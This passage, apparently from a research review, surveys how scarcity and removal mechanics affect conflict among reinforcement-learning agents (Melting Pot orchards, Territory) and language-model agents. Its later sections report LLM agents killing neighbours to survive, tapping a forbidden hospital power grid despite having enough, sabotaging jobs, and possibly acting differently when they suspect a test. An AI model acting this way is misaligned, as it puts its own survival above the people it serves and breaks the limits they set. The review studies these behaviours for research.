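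Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the way rooms separate the harvesters. On the map with one entrance per room, one selfish agent could not do severe damage alone, because after emptying one room it still had to find its way into the other. Walls that slow down an overharvester can therefore protect apples without agents shooting each other. But a single entrance also makes a room easier to guard, which led to greater inequality in the experiments of Perolat and colleagues. A designer could instead give each agent a private plot that others cannot enter, so that no agent needs a beam to defend it.

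### Shorter and longer removals

None of these studies varied the removal time alone. In the earlier worked example, an attack was worthwhile only if it removed the rival for at least 18 steps, so it would not have been worthwhile if the removal time were cut from 25 steps to 12. That example didn't count the apples that removing a rival saves for the future, which could make even a short removal worthwhile when a patch is close to collapse.

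In *OpenSocialJax*, where a time-out lasts 12 steps, one agent recorded in its notes that hitting the worst overharvester once or twice had not stopped it. This is only an anecdote, from a world that also differed in its agents, maps and number of harvesters, but it illustrates the risk that short removals may be too weak to relieve the pressure on the orchard. If agents then gave up on tagging, they would be peaceful but soon run out of apples, much as in the version without beams.

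If removal were permanent, the first death in the invented patch would leave two agents, which the patch can support, and neither would gain from removing the other. With time-outs, the third agent keeps returning, so the others have to keep removing it. Permanent removal might therefore lead to lasting peace, but only after enough agents had died for the patch to support the rest. Nobody appears to have tried this in the commons game.

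### Rewarding restraint directly

Wu's other agents were both more peaceful and more sustainable than the basic learners, so peace and sustainability can increase together. These agents rated each other and in most versions shared their ratings, as people do through gossip. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view or shoot an agent with a good reputation, and rose if they saw it leave such an apple alone. Shooting an agent with a bad reputation carried no penalty.

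The average harvest rose above 110 apples per agent, more than double the basic figure. The harvest was highest when opinions reached the whole population, but rewards were less equal and peace was slightly lower than when opinions spread only to nearby agents. Wu suggests that agents with a bad reputation may have become targets for everyone and found it hard to recover.

Each agent in this experiment received its own reputation as a reward at every step, so reputation did not work only through the threat of retaliation. The reward ranged from −1 to 1 and could therefore add or subtract up to 1,000 points over an episode in which the agents collected little more than 100 apples. This gave the agents a direct and very large incentive to leave apples unpicked and not shoot. The result shows that such an incentive can produce peace and a lasting harvest, but it does not show that gossip alone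 would make selfish agents behave this way.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also obtained restraint by changing what agents valued. Their seven-agent version replaced the time-out with a fine, so hitting a rival did not reduce the number of harvesters. Ordinary learners overharvested. Agents that cared about how well the others were doing, which they judged from their own experience of similar situations, collected twice as much in total and ate their apples four times as late on average.

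## Tests with unfamiliar partners: the Melting Pot suite

The agents that learned restraint in the commons game did so with their training partners, and such habits may depend on which partners are present. For example, an agent has no reason to learn to defend itself if its partners never attack, and it never learns to recognise uncooperative partners if all of its partners cooperate.

In one game from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, eight agents collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting. When one agent fires its beam at another, the tokens each is carrying determine how many points both earn, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier. The agent that earns less then sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. Agents trained on a reward shared by the whole group earned 19 to 23 points each among familiar partners, while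 agents trained on their own reward earned about 7. When two of the eight players were unfamiliar agents that defected, the reward-sharing agents earned only 6 to 7 points, slightly less than the selfish ones. Two defectors can do this much damage because a cooperator that meets one earns nothing and then has to sit out.

### A familiar world with strangers in it

Each Melting Pot test, or scenario, places the tested agents in a world they know (a map, its objects and its rules) with partners they have never met. The partners come from a background population that the suite's designers trained in advance. Researchers can train their own agents in the world for as long as they like, but not with these partners. They then freeze the agents' policies, so during the test an agent can adapt only by using what it sees and remembers.

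The designers shaped the unfamiliar partners' behavior mostly through extra rewards during training. For one orchard, they produced aggressive harvesters by training agents alongside others that earned points for zapping, and peaceful harvesters by deducting points for zapping.

In a resident scenario, the tested agents outnumber the strangers. This tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. In a visitor scenario, the strangers are the majority and the tested agents have to fit in with them. The main score is the average return of the tested agents alone. The first version of the suite had 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0, by Agapiou and colleagues, has over 50 worlds and over 250 scenarios.

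Reward sizes vary widely between worlds, so the designers also rescale the scores. Usually, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and a specialist, which is trained directly on the scenario with the strangers present, scores 1.

The rescaled scores can mislead, as they did in Coins, a two-player game without weapons. Each player is assigned a coin colour. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take only their own coins, each coin adds 1 to their combined score. If both take coins of either colour, half the coins they pick up take 2 points from the other player, and the combined score averages 0.

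In Coins, a player earns most by taking every coin it can if its partner always cooperates or always defects. But some of the strangers retaliate. One kind responds to a single coin of the wrong colour by taking every coin it can for the next 100 steps, so a player facing it earns most by sticking to its own colour. None of the standard learners that Agapiou and colleagues tried learned to cooperate in Coins. The learners' rescaled scores still looked good because the random agent did so badly.

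### Orchards with and without rooms

The three Commons Harvest worlds use the apple commons, with the same slow regrowth as *SocialJax*. An agent that gets zapped leaves the game for a while and then returns. The maps differ in how easily agents can keep others out:

- In Open, the apple patches lie in a field that everyone can reach.
- In Closed, the apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend.
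- In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to defend it.

A temporary removal can have a lasting effect if the remaining agents can defend a room. In the version 2.0 Partnership map, a removed agent never reappears inside the room, so it must pass a guard in a narrow corridor to get back in. The defenders may therefore keep the extra apples, *b* in the reward balance, long after the removal ends.

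The first version of the suite had sixteen players in each orchard. Its designers trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish form and a reward-sharing form that maximised the group's average return. The table shows the average number of apples per tested agent for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall results, in tests where all the strangers are quick to zap.

| World and type of agent | Familiar partners only | 2 strangers | 6 strangers | 12 strangers |
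|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, selfish | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 | – |
| Open, reward-sharing | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 | – |
| Closed, selfish | 99.4 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 81.2 |
| Closed, reward-sharing | 26.1 | 26.0 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Partnership, selfish | 21.1 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 102.4 |
| Partnership, reward-sharing | 45.3 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 52.6 |

In Open, selfish agents collected about 16 apples each regardless of their partners. Agents acting at random collected 30 when grouped together, presumably because they harvested too inefficiently to deplete the orchard. Among familiar partners, reward-sharing agents collected four times as many apples as selfish ones, but replacing two of the sixteen with greedy strangers cut their harvest by more than 60 percent. With six strangers, they did worse than the selfish agents. Greedy partners did little harm to selfish agents because those agents were already overharvesting.

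In Closed, the selfish agents did better in every mix, and the same was true of the other two algorithms. The reward-sharing agents also did much worse among themselves, where their training objective was exactly the average that the table reports. They would have nearly quadrupled their own reward by copying the selfish agents' policies, so they did poorly because they failed to learn a better policy, not because sharing rewards gave them a reason to avoid guarding a room. When an agent's reward depends on the harvest of sixteen players, the agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, whereas a selfish agent that holds a room gets a much clearer signal.

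Partnership is harder to interpret. The selfish agents collected more as aggressive strangers replaced their familiar partners, so the strangers were probably worse at competing for apples than other selfish agents were.

The designers also wanted to test agents with trustworthy strangers, but they didn't know how to train agents to trust each other. Instead, they penalised the strangers during training for crossing the middle of a room. The strangers learned to stay on their own side, so each guarded its own entrance and harvested its half with restraint. A tested agent in the other half would therefore have a reliable partner.

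Reward-sharing agents did surprisingly badly with these good partners. Reward-sharing V-MPO agents collected 25.6 apples each with four good partners in the group, 12.5 with eight and 4.6 with twelve. Selfish V-MPO agents collected 24.6, 28.3 and 35.1. A good partner helps only the agent that shares its room, and it zaps any other agent that tries to enter. The reward-sharing agents may have ended up outside these rooms, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

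These results partly support the idea that selfish agents do better where one agent can exclude the rest. The idea matches the results in Closed, and in the other two orchards when all the partners are familiar. But selfish agents also came out ahead in Open when there were six strangers, even though no agent there had a room to defend, so the share of strangers in the group matters as well as the map.

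That would also fit the results from version 2.0, where reward-sharing agents did best in Open and Partnership. Its orchards have seven players, and both Open scenarios include two strangers, or 29 percent of the group. In the older Open, reward-sharing agents still did better when strangers made up 12 percent of the group, but did worse at 38 percent. The two versions differ in other ways, so this is only a rough consistency check.

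The orchards also differ in more than their entrances, and the first version's scores come from a single training run per algorithm in each world. The 2017 commons experiment by Perolat and colleagues is better evidence about walls because it compared maps with different numbers of entrances, although it didn't include strangers.

### Territory and permanent removal

In the Territory worlds, players claim walls by painting them. In version 2.0, the paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. Two hits from the zapping beam remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all of that player's walls become free to claim. Two hits also destroy a wall permanently.

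Suppose an agent removes a neighbour that holds 20 walls and repaints them all at once. Starting 25 steps later, it earns an extra 0.2 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth about 15 points at the time of the attack. The agent's own walls keep earning points while it fights, so *c* includes little lost reward and consists mostly of risks: the neighbour may shoot first, other players may invade the agent's undefended land, and stray shots may destroy walls it hoped to claim.

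In Territory: Rooms, the nine players start in separate rooms, so there is an obvious peaceful way to divide the map. An invader has to break through walls, which reduces the land that is left to win. It also leaves its own room empty, which gives its neighbours a reason to invade in turn. The first version, in which paint took 100 steps to become active, produced these scores:

| Tested agents | Familiar partners only | With 1 aggressive stranger | Alone with 8 aggressive strangers |
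|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| A3C, reward-sharing | 199 | 160 | 13 |
| OPRE, selfish | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| OPRE, reward-sharing | 112 | 71 | 15 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 54 | 128 | 6 |
| V-MPO, reward-sharing | 233 | 162 | 4 |
| Specialist trained on the scenario | – | 204 | 273 |

A3C is a standard actor-critic method, and OPRE was designed for worlds with several agents. The selfish A3C agents earned 236 points each among familiar partners. The designers expected overly aggressive policies to do very badly when every player used the same policy. These agents still earned 230 in that test, so they had probably learned to divide the map fairly peacefully. They earned about a fifth less with one aggressive neighbour, and a single agent facing eight aggressors earned almost 90 percent less.

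An agent could still do well in the scenario in the last column, where the specialist earned 273 points against the same eight aggressors, more than any of the groups earned among familiar partners. The aggressors often fought each other, so a visitor that stayed out of the way could take over land after a battle. The agents trained among themselves had not learned to defend a room against constant attack or to benefit from fights between other players.

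The selfish V-MPO agents earned only 54 points among themselves but more than twice as much when a trained aggressor replaced one of them, so they may have been more destructive than the aggressor. The selfish groups trained with the other two algorithms prospered under the same rules. With only one run of each, we can't tell whether the algorithm or chance made the difference.

### High scores from eliminating rivals

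An agent can do well in Melting Pot by leaving others alone or by getting rid of them, and we can't tell which it did from its return. In one version 2.0 scenario on the Territory: Open map, the tested agent joins eight players that never move. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the agent can rationally claim a very large share of the walls, or even all of them if it first zaps its potential competitors. An agent that permanently removed eight harmless neighbours could therefore get an excellent score.

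The idle players are an extreme case, but another scenario is closer to ordinary competition. In the first version of the same map, eight tested agents met one stranger that painted as many walls as it could and rarely fired. The designers wrote that the right response was often to zap it early, removing it so that the others could divide the land by their usual convention.

The scores also don't measure how the tested agents divide the rewards among themselves. In Closed, the group average may be high even when a few agents hold the rooms and leave the rest with almost nothing. The agents could reach the same average by taking turns inside. Agapiou and colleagues say that they have never seen agents learn to do this, and that the score would not be higher if they did.

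Researchers can learn more by also measuring the strangers' returns. In the first version, strangers generally earned more with reward-sharing agents than with selfish ones. The main exceptions were worlds where the reward-sharing agents had failed to learn the task and so made poor partners. The strangers' returns give some idea of the harm that tested agents cause, but a stranger loses reward both when another agent zaps it and when another agent gets to the apples first. To separate the two, researchers would need to count removals, as the older measure of peace does.

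### When the victim is also useful

In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, agents have a reason to attack that has little to do with removing competitors. Sixteen players share 348 plants in three colours. Each unripe plant ripens with probability 0.000005*n* per step, where *n* is the number of plants of its colour, so plants ripen faster when more of them share a colour. The field produces at most about 0.2 ripe berries per step if the colours are equally common, compared with 0.6 if all the plants are the same colour. Everyone gains from settling on one colour, but players disagree about which, because each gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

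In this game, the beam's first hit freezes a player, and the second removes it and fines it 10 points. Suppose two hits keep a player from eating for 50 steps in a field of mixed colours. If the other fifteen players share the berries it would have eaten equally, each gains about 0.04 of a berry. Shooting a player for its berries is therefore hardly worthwhile, unless the attacker and its victim are heading for the same ripe berry. Stopping a player from planting the wrong colour can be worth far more, since agreement on one colour triples the supply.

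The fine also makes random fighting very harmful. In the first version, agents acting at random scored −17.8 on average. Agents can lose points only through the fine, so each must have been removed nearly twice per episode on average, if not more.

Whether removing a player makes sense here depends on what it has been planting. When four tested agents joined twelve strangers that all planted green berries, the selfish agents earned 126 to 140 points each, at least twice as much as among familiar partners. They ate the berries the strangers planted, even though they preferred red ones. Each stranger competed for the berries but also helped to grow them, so it had a high *k*. Reward-sharing agents earned only 14 to 39 points with the same strangers.

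The Predator-Prey worlds in version 2.0 show this trade-off clearly. A predator can eat another predator, which earns it nothing but removes a competitor for the prey for 200 steps. But on one map, the prey start in a safe area with a narrow exit, and the predators catch more if enough of them guard it. Agapiou and colleagues stress that predators on this map should resist eating each other, because the prey escape more easily when there are fewer guards. A fellow predator therefore has both a *b* and a *k*, and the map affects which is larger.

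A predator can't eat its target if there are more prey than predators within three squares, not counting prey that are eating an acorn. A tight group therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success, *p*, to zero. But each prey animal has an incentive to leave the group, because it may then reach food first.

### Agents that guard their trees

Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method from Duque and colleagues, scored much higher in the version 2.0 Open orchard. Five tested agents shared the orchard with two strangers that overharvested. The strangers zapped others in one scenario but never in the other. The rescaled scores were 1.78 and 1.48, an average of 1.63. The best average among the other methods was 0.94.

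A score above 1 means that the agents beat a selfish specialist, not that they are superhuman or better than the best possible training. Specialists do badly in Open because they overharvest too. In the first version, the specialist facing two strangers collected 16.1 apples, no more than the ordinary selfish agents. The comparison with other methods is more informative, but some of the gap may come from picking the best run. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of the Melting Pot contest, which is based on the suite, and chose the best agent from ten training runs, then tested it 100 times. The suite's own baseline scores are averages over three runs.

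How the agents earned their score matters more for the question of removal. Duque and colleagues varied β, the weight that an agent gives to aligning its actions with the interests of others:

| Weight β | What the agents learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Eat apples as fast as possible | Greedy harvesting in most runs |
| 1 | Guard a patch, zap intruders and eat with some restraint | Best score with strangers |
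| 2 | Move around fixed routes and leave some apples in each patch | Highest return for the group as a whole, but a poor score with strangers |

The most cooperative agents did best with each other but were easy for greedy strangers to exploit. The agents that did best among strangers harvested apples with restraint and used force against anyone who came near the apples. Their score suggests that removing intruders helps an agent that harvests with restraint, because intruders would otherwise eat the apples it has left to grow. The score is therefore not evidence that removal had become unprofitable in Open.

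In the original commons experiment, taggers outperformed peaceful agents that probably overharvested. Here the less aggressive agents harvested with restraint but still did worse than the guards when greedy strangers were present. However, the descriptions of the three policies come from watching sample episodes, and Duque and colleagues don't report how often the agents zapped or test a guard that never zaps.

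The Advantage Alignment agents may have benefited as much from how they were trained as from the method itself. In each training game, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions of it, the same split as in the test. They had therefore practised with a minority that behaved differently, much as the agents in the experiments by Baker and by Weis and colleagues learned to reciprocate by meeting varied partners. Both Open scenarios keep the tested agents in the majority, so it remains unclear how one or two guards would fare among a majority of unfamiliar, greedy agents.

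## Scarcity and conflict among language-model agents

The Melting Pot agents met strangers, but they had already learned to play in the same worlds. Agents built on large language models usually get no such practice. A language model is a neural network trained to predict human text. To turn it into an agent, researchers write a prompt that describes a situation and lists the possible actions, and the model replies with the action it chooses. The network usually doesn't change during the experiment. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that the behaviour of such agents can then become more complex only through changes in their shared environment, such as texts they leave for each other.

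An environment can still influence these agents because it determines what the prompt contains. A model may choose differently when the prompt includes its low energy level or a record of past attacks. But no reward signal pushes it toward the more rewarding action. A Gathering agent that loses apples by firing will gradually fire less, while a language-model agent may keep making the same mistake. The reward balance therefore shows which actions would benefit an agent with a given goal, but it doesn't predict what a language model will do. If the prompt sets no goal, it is also unclear what counts as a gain.

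### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models as agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Each agent used 1 unit of energy per step to stay still and 2 to move, and died when it ran out. It could give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

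In runs of 1,000 steps with food that grew back, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also shared and attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini agents shared little and did not attack. Agents from some models therefore shared when food was plentiful, but plentiful food did not always prevent attacks.

For the scarcity test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. They also tried adding a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

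| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

An agent that stays still can live for about 20 steps. If it kills the other agent at once, it gains up to 20 more units and can live about twice as long. The rules mention no penalty for attacking, and a dead victim can't retaliate. For an agent that wanted only to stay alive, attacking would be at least as good as waiting, whatever the other agent did. All eight models faced these incentives, but five never attacked.

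Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models, but only GPT-4o attacked in more than 80 percent of trials, and GPT-4.1 never attacked. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with only six trials per model for each prompt, which would make GPT-4o's 83 percent five trials out of six. Unlike Gathering, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because nobody ran the same two-agent trial with food nearby.

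### A battery that could save everyone

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of the same model each needed 12.5 units of power to survive for 13 turns. In the scarce condition, each agent started with 10 units and a shared battery held another 10, just enough for all four to survive if each drew 2.5.

An agent could draw up to 5 units per turn, so two agents could empty the battery and leave the others to run out. But an agent whose only goal is to survive gains nothing by taking more than 2.5 units, though it might still do so if it expects the others to get to the battery first.

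The agents could not attack each other, but they could tap a city power grid for 10 units at a time. The prompt described this as forbidden because it took power from hospitals and homes. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times in each of three conditions. The table shows the average number of the four agents' combined taps for five of the models.

| Model | Start with 30 units each | Start with 15 units each | Start with 10 units each | Survival when starting with 10 |
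|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

The top three models tapped the grid more often as their starting power fell, and Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that scarcity made many models less ethical. But most of that increase came between the first two conditions, where every agent started with enough power to survive without doing anything. In the scarce condition, the Gemini agents took about 360 units from the grid to cover a total shortage of 10. These agents seem to have reacted to a low number, or just to the chance of getting more, instead of working out what they needed. On turn 5 of 13, one Gemini agent called 16 units dangerously low, although it could use at most nine before the end.

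Claude 3.5 Haiku agents hardly ever used the grid, but fewer than half of them survived in the scarce condition, so they had also failed to divide the battery. Agents of all 11 models rarely gave each other power. Like the independent learners in the apple commons, they failed to share a resource that could have supported them all.

### Fewer jobs and cheap sabotage

Scarcity had less effect on agents that earned their resources separately. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) placed five small open models in a simulated economy for 30 rounds. Generating text uses energy, with larger models using more, and an agent shuts down when its energy runs out. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, which serve as jobs, and those that correctly answer the same question split the reward. They can also donate energy, which is the only way to revive an agent that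 has shut down.

Hansen and colleagues told the agents either to maximise their own energy or to maximise the group's total. They then cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. The table shows the number of rounds, out of 30, that each model remained active, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
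| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Qwen3-8B lasted for fewer rounds, but the three smallest models did about as well as before. Under the group goal, two of them went from using more energy than they gained to gaining more than they used. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs reduced the effort of deciding what to do. With only five runs and large variation between them, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

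A simpler reason the cut did so little damage is that six jobs are still enough for five agents to have one each. Agents picked the same job more often and had fewer well-paid jobs to choose from, but a rival's work did not have to reduce an agent's own earnings. In the reward balance, *b* could stay small, much as it does in Gathering when apples return quickly enough for both players. An experiment with two or three jobs per round would test scarcity better.

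Hansen and colleagues also added a sabotage action to the version with 12 jobs. An agent could use its turn and 10 units of energy to make one job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, and only when its goal was its own energy. Sabotage gave the saboteur no energy, while even an easy job gave 200 units, so an agent that could do the jobs had good reason to work instead. Qwen3-8B had less to gain from working, because in the basic version it used almost twice as much energy as it gained.

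We can infer little from the rarity of sabotage about what these agents would do with a weapon that let them take a rival's energy. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes a world with such a weapon. A successful attack removes the victim and gives the attacker everything the victim owned, while a failed attack has no effect. The chance of success is one half when both agents have equal resources, and it rises with the attacker's advantage. Researchers could penalize failed attacks in this world and increase the penalty until agents stopped attacking. None of the language-model experiments described here varied the consequences or strength of attacks in this way, so they have no result to compare with the finding that evolved agents attacked less when their attacks were weaker.

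### Partners and pre-emptive killing

In the hunter-gatherer simulation by Zhou and colleagues, each run began with eight agents controlled by GPT-5 mini, two of each moral type. When resources were scarce, agents occasionally killed each other. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that rivals who would never share or help threatened their survival. Agents that cared only about their kin also attacked selfish ones pre-emptively.

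This resembles the spiral of fear that Baliga and Sjöström described. It also fits the role of *k* in the reward balance, because a selfish neighbour was worth little as a partner. Agents that cared about everyone did not see others as threats in this way and avoided such attacks.

Zhou and colleagues partly attribute selfish agents' failure to the killings, but the survival counts don't show that these agents did worse under scarcity. They lasted to the end in two of eight runs with plentiful resources and one of four with scarce resources, a quarter in both cases. Kin-focused agents' survival fell much more, from six of eight runs to none of four. The counts for all four types under scarcity also matched those from runs where resources stayed plentiful but agents had only one round to talk before acting. Killing may have contributed to the outcome under scarcity, but a failure to find hunting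 partners could produce the same pattern.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity in finer steps. Sixteen agents controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded and fought on a small grid. Each attack cost 1 token, a secondary currency in the game. Pasichnyk kept the food supply constant and raised the amount each agent had to eat per turn from 2 to 7. Two runs at the lowest requirement had 76 and 85 attacks, while one run at the highest had 19.

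At the highest level of scarcity, the agents starved so quickly that the game ended after 20 turns instead of 60, so they had less time to attack. Attacks still made up 9 percent of actions, compared with about 12 or 13 percent at the lowest level, so a living agent attacked nearly as often when food was short. By contrast, learners in Gathering fired much more when apples were scarce. Pasichnyk's agents may have been fighting out of habit rather than over food, though most levels had only a single run.

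In another version, agents could reproduce, but only with a partner. No agent attacked in 40 turns, although each needed as little food as in the runs with 76 and 85 attacks. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided attacking potential mates, which would be an example of *k* outweighing *b*. But this was one run, and it also used a smaller map and let agents send messages. To find out whether the need for a partner made the difference, researchers would have to repeat the run with the same map and messaging but let agents reproduce alone.

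### When agents know the final round

Language-model agents can respond to how long a game will last, which learners would have to discover through play. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose between attacking and doing nothing in each of up to ten periods. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The agents received a ranking of outcomes that matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no numerical payoffs. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, 20 with each of four models.

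| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages, unknown length | 43% |

The games had the same maximum length in every condition, so the second row shows the effect of knowing when the game ends, not of game length. The result matches the argument that cooperation unravels backwards from the last round, which the agents used in their written reasoning. Strictly, though, that argument implies an attack in the first period, and agents that knew when the game would end kept the peace for 1.7 periods on average. In two-agent games of unknown length, nearly all the wars began immediately.

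The extra conflict with a third agent may come largely from having one more agent that could start it. If two agents attack independently and at least one does so in 65 percent of games, three such agents would produce an attack in about 79 percent. This comparison is rough because the models differed a lot in aggression.

These games can't show whether retaliation keeps language-model agents peaceful, because no one can respond after the first attack. An agent given only a ranking of outcomes also can't work out whether an attack is worth the loss of future peace. Conflict fell when agents could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. Most of the learners discussed earlier had no language in which to make promises.

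### Voting to remove a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents remove each other through rules they vote on instead of by force. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. They can propose rules, written as short computer programs, and a rule takes effect if a majority votes for it. Rules can exile a member. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition.

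In the harshest condition, the fishery's sustainable catch falls to 28 fish per round, exactly enough for four agents. Exiling one agent early could therefore save the rest, just as permanently removing one of the three agents could save the hypothetical apple patch. Across all three levels of scarcity, 17 percent of proposals visibly called for removing a named member, but fewer than 2 percent of those passed.

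Rehm then gave the community a treasury of 100 extra units, which agents could share out by passing a law. The agents almost stopped proposing exile. Runs that reached the end without anyone starving rose from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40, and ten of those 11 kept all five members. This is the clearest sign in these studies that abundance can reduce attempts to remove others. It agrees with the finding from Gathering, although these agents had never experienced the result of an exile in an earlier game.

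The form of the proposal also mattered. Rehm showed agents several versions of a law from an earlier game. About 8 percent of votes supported the version that would remove a named member immediately. Support was 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the ballot named nobody, and 33 percent when the ballot named the future victim. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the unnamed, delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

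### Incentives, stories, wording or a suspected test

Incentives can explain why agents ignored sabotage that earned them nothing and why a full treasury made exile unattractive. But GPT-4o killed its neighbour and GPT-4.1 did not, and incentives can't explain that difference because both faced the same situation. If the same agents still take more than they need when given plenty of everything, scarcity is not the main cause. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tests this with a shared resource, and several of Mohammadi and Yavari's models still took more than they needed.

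Masumori and Ikegami think that models pick up survival habits from human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about resources and danger. That would explain why agents attack without any training in the environment, and differences in later training might explain why some models share instead. But it is hard to tell imitation from reasoning, since an agent that attacks because the last period is near may have worked out the incentives or may be repeating a textbook argument. Researchers could test this by keeping the rules and replacing words such as "attack" and "die" with neutral labels. Masumori and Ikegami tried a limited version, changing "attack and kill" to "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests.

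The evidence for the effect of wording is better, because researchers changed the text while keeping the rules the same. In Rehm's harshest condition, agents accepted their own removal in 91 percent of votes after a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest. In the Energy Society, agents with the individual goal never donated in the basic version, while donations made up 29 percent of Gemma4-E4B's actions under the group goal. A stated goal works for a language model much as a reward does for a learner, so the Energy Society result is comparable to training learners on a shared reward.

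Wording can also reduce tapping without changing the agents' goal. When Mohammadi and Yavari's system told Qwen 2.5 72B agents after each tap that they felt guilty, the average number of taps under scarcity fell from 31.3 to 6.9. Describing guilt in the initial instructions reduced the average only to 20.8, and some agents then planned to tap the grid first and make amends later.

It is harder to judge whether agents behaved differently because they suspected a test. The closest check is the "game" sentence, which reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five trials in six to one in six. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the sentence could also have made the model expect an evaluation or draw on friendlier stories about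 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence.

All of these experiments used models older or smaller than the strongest available in late 2026, so the attack rates may not hold for current models. Anyone repeating the experiments should also measure whether the agents recognise the scenario as a test, for example by asking them after the last turn.
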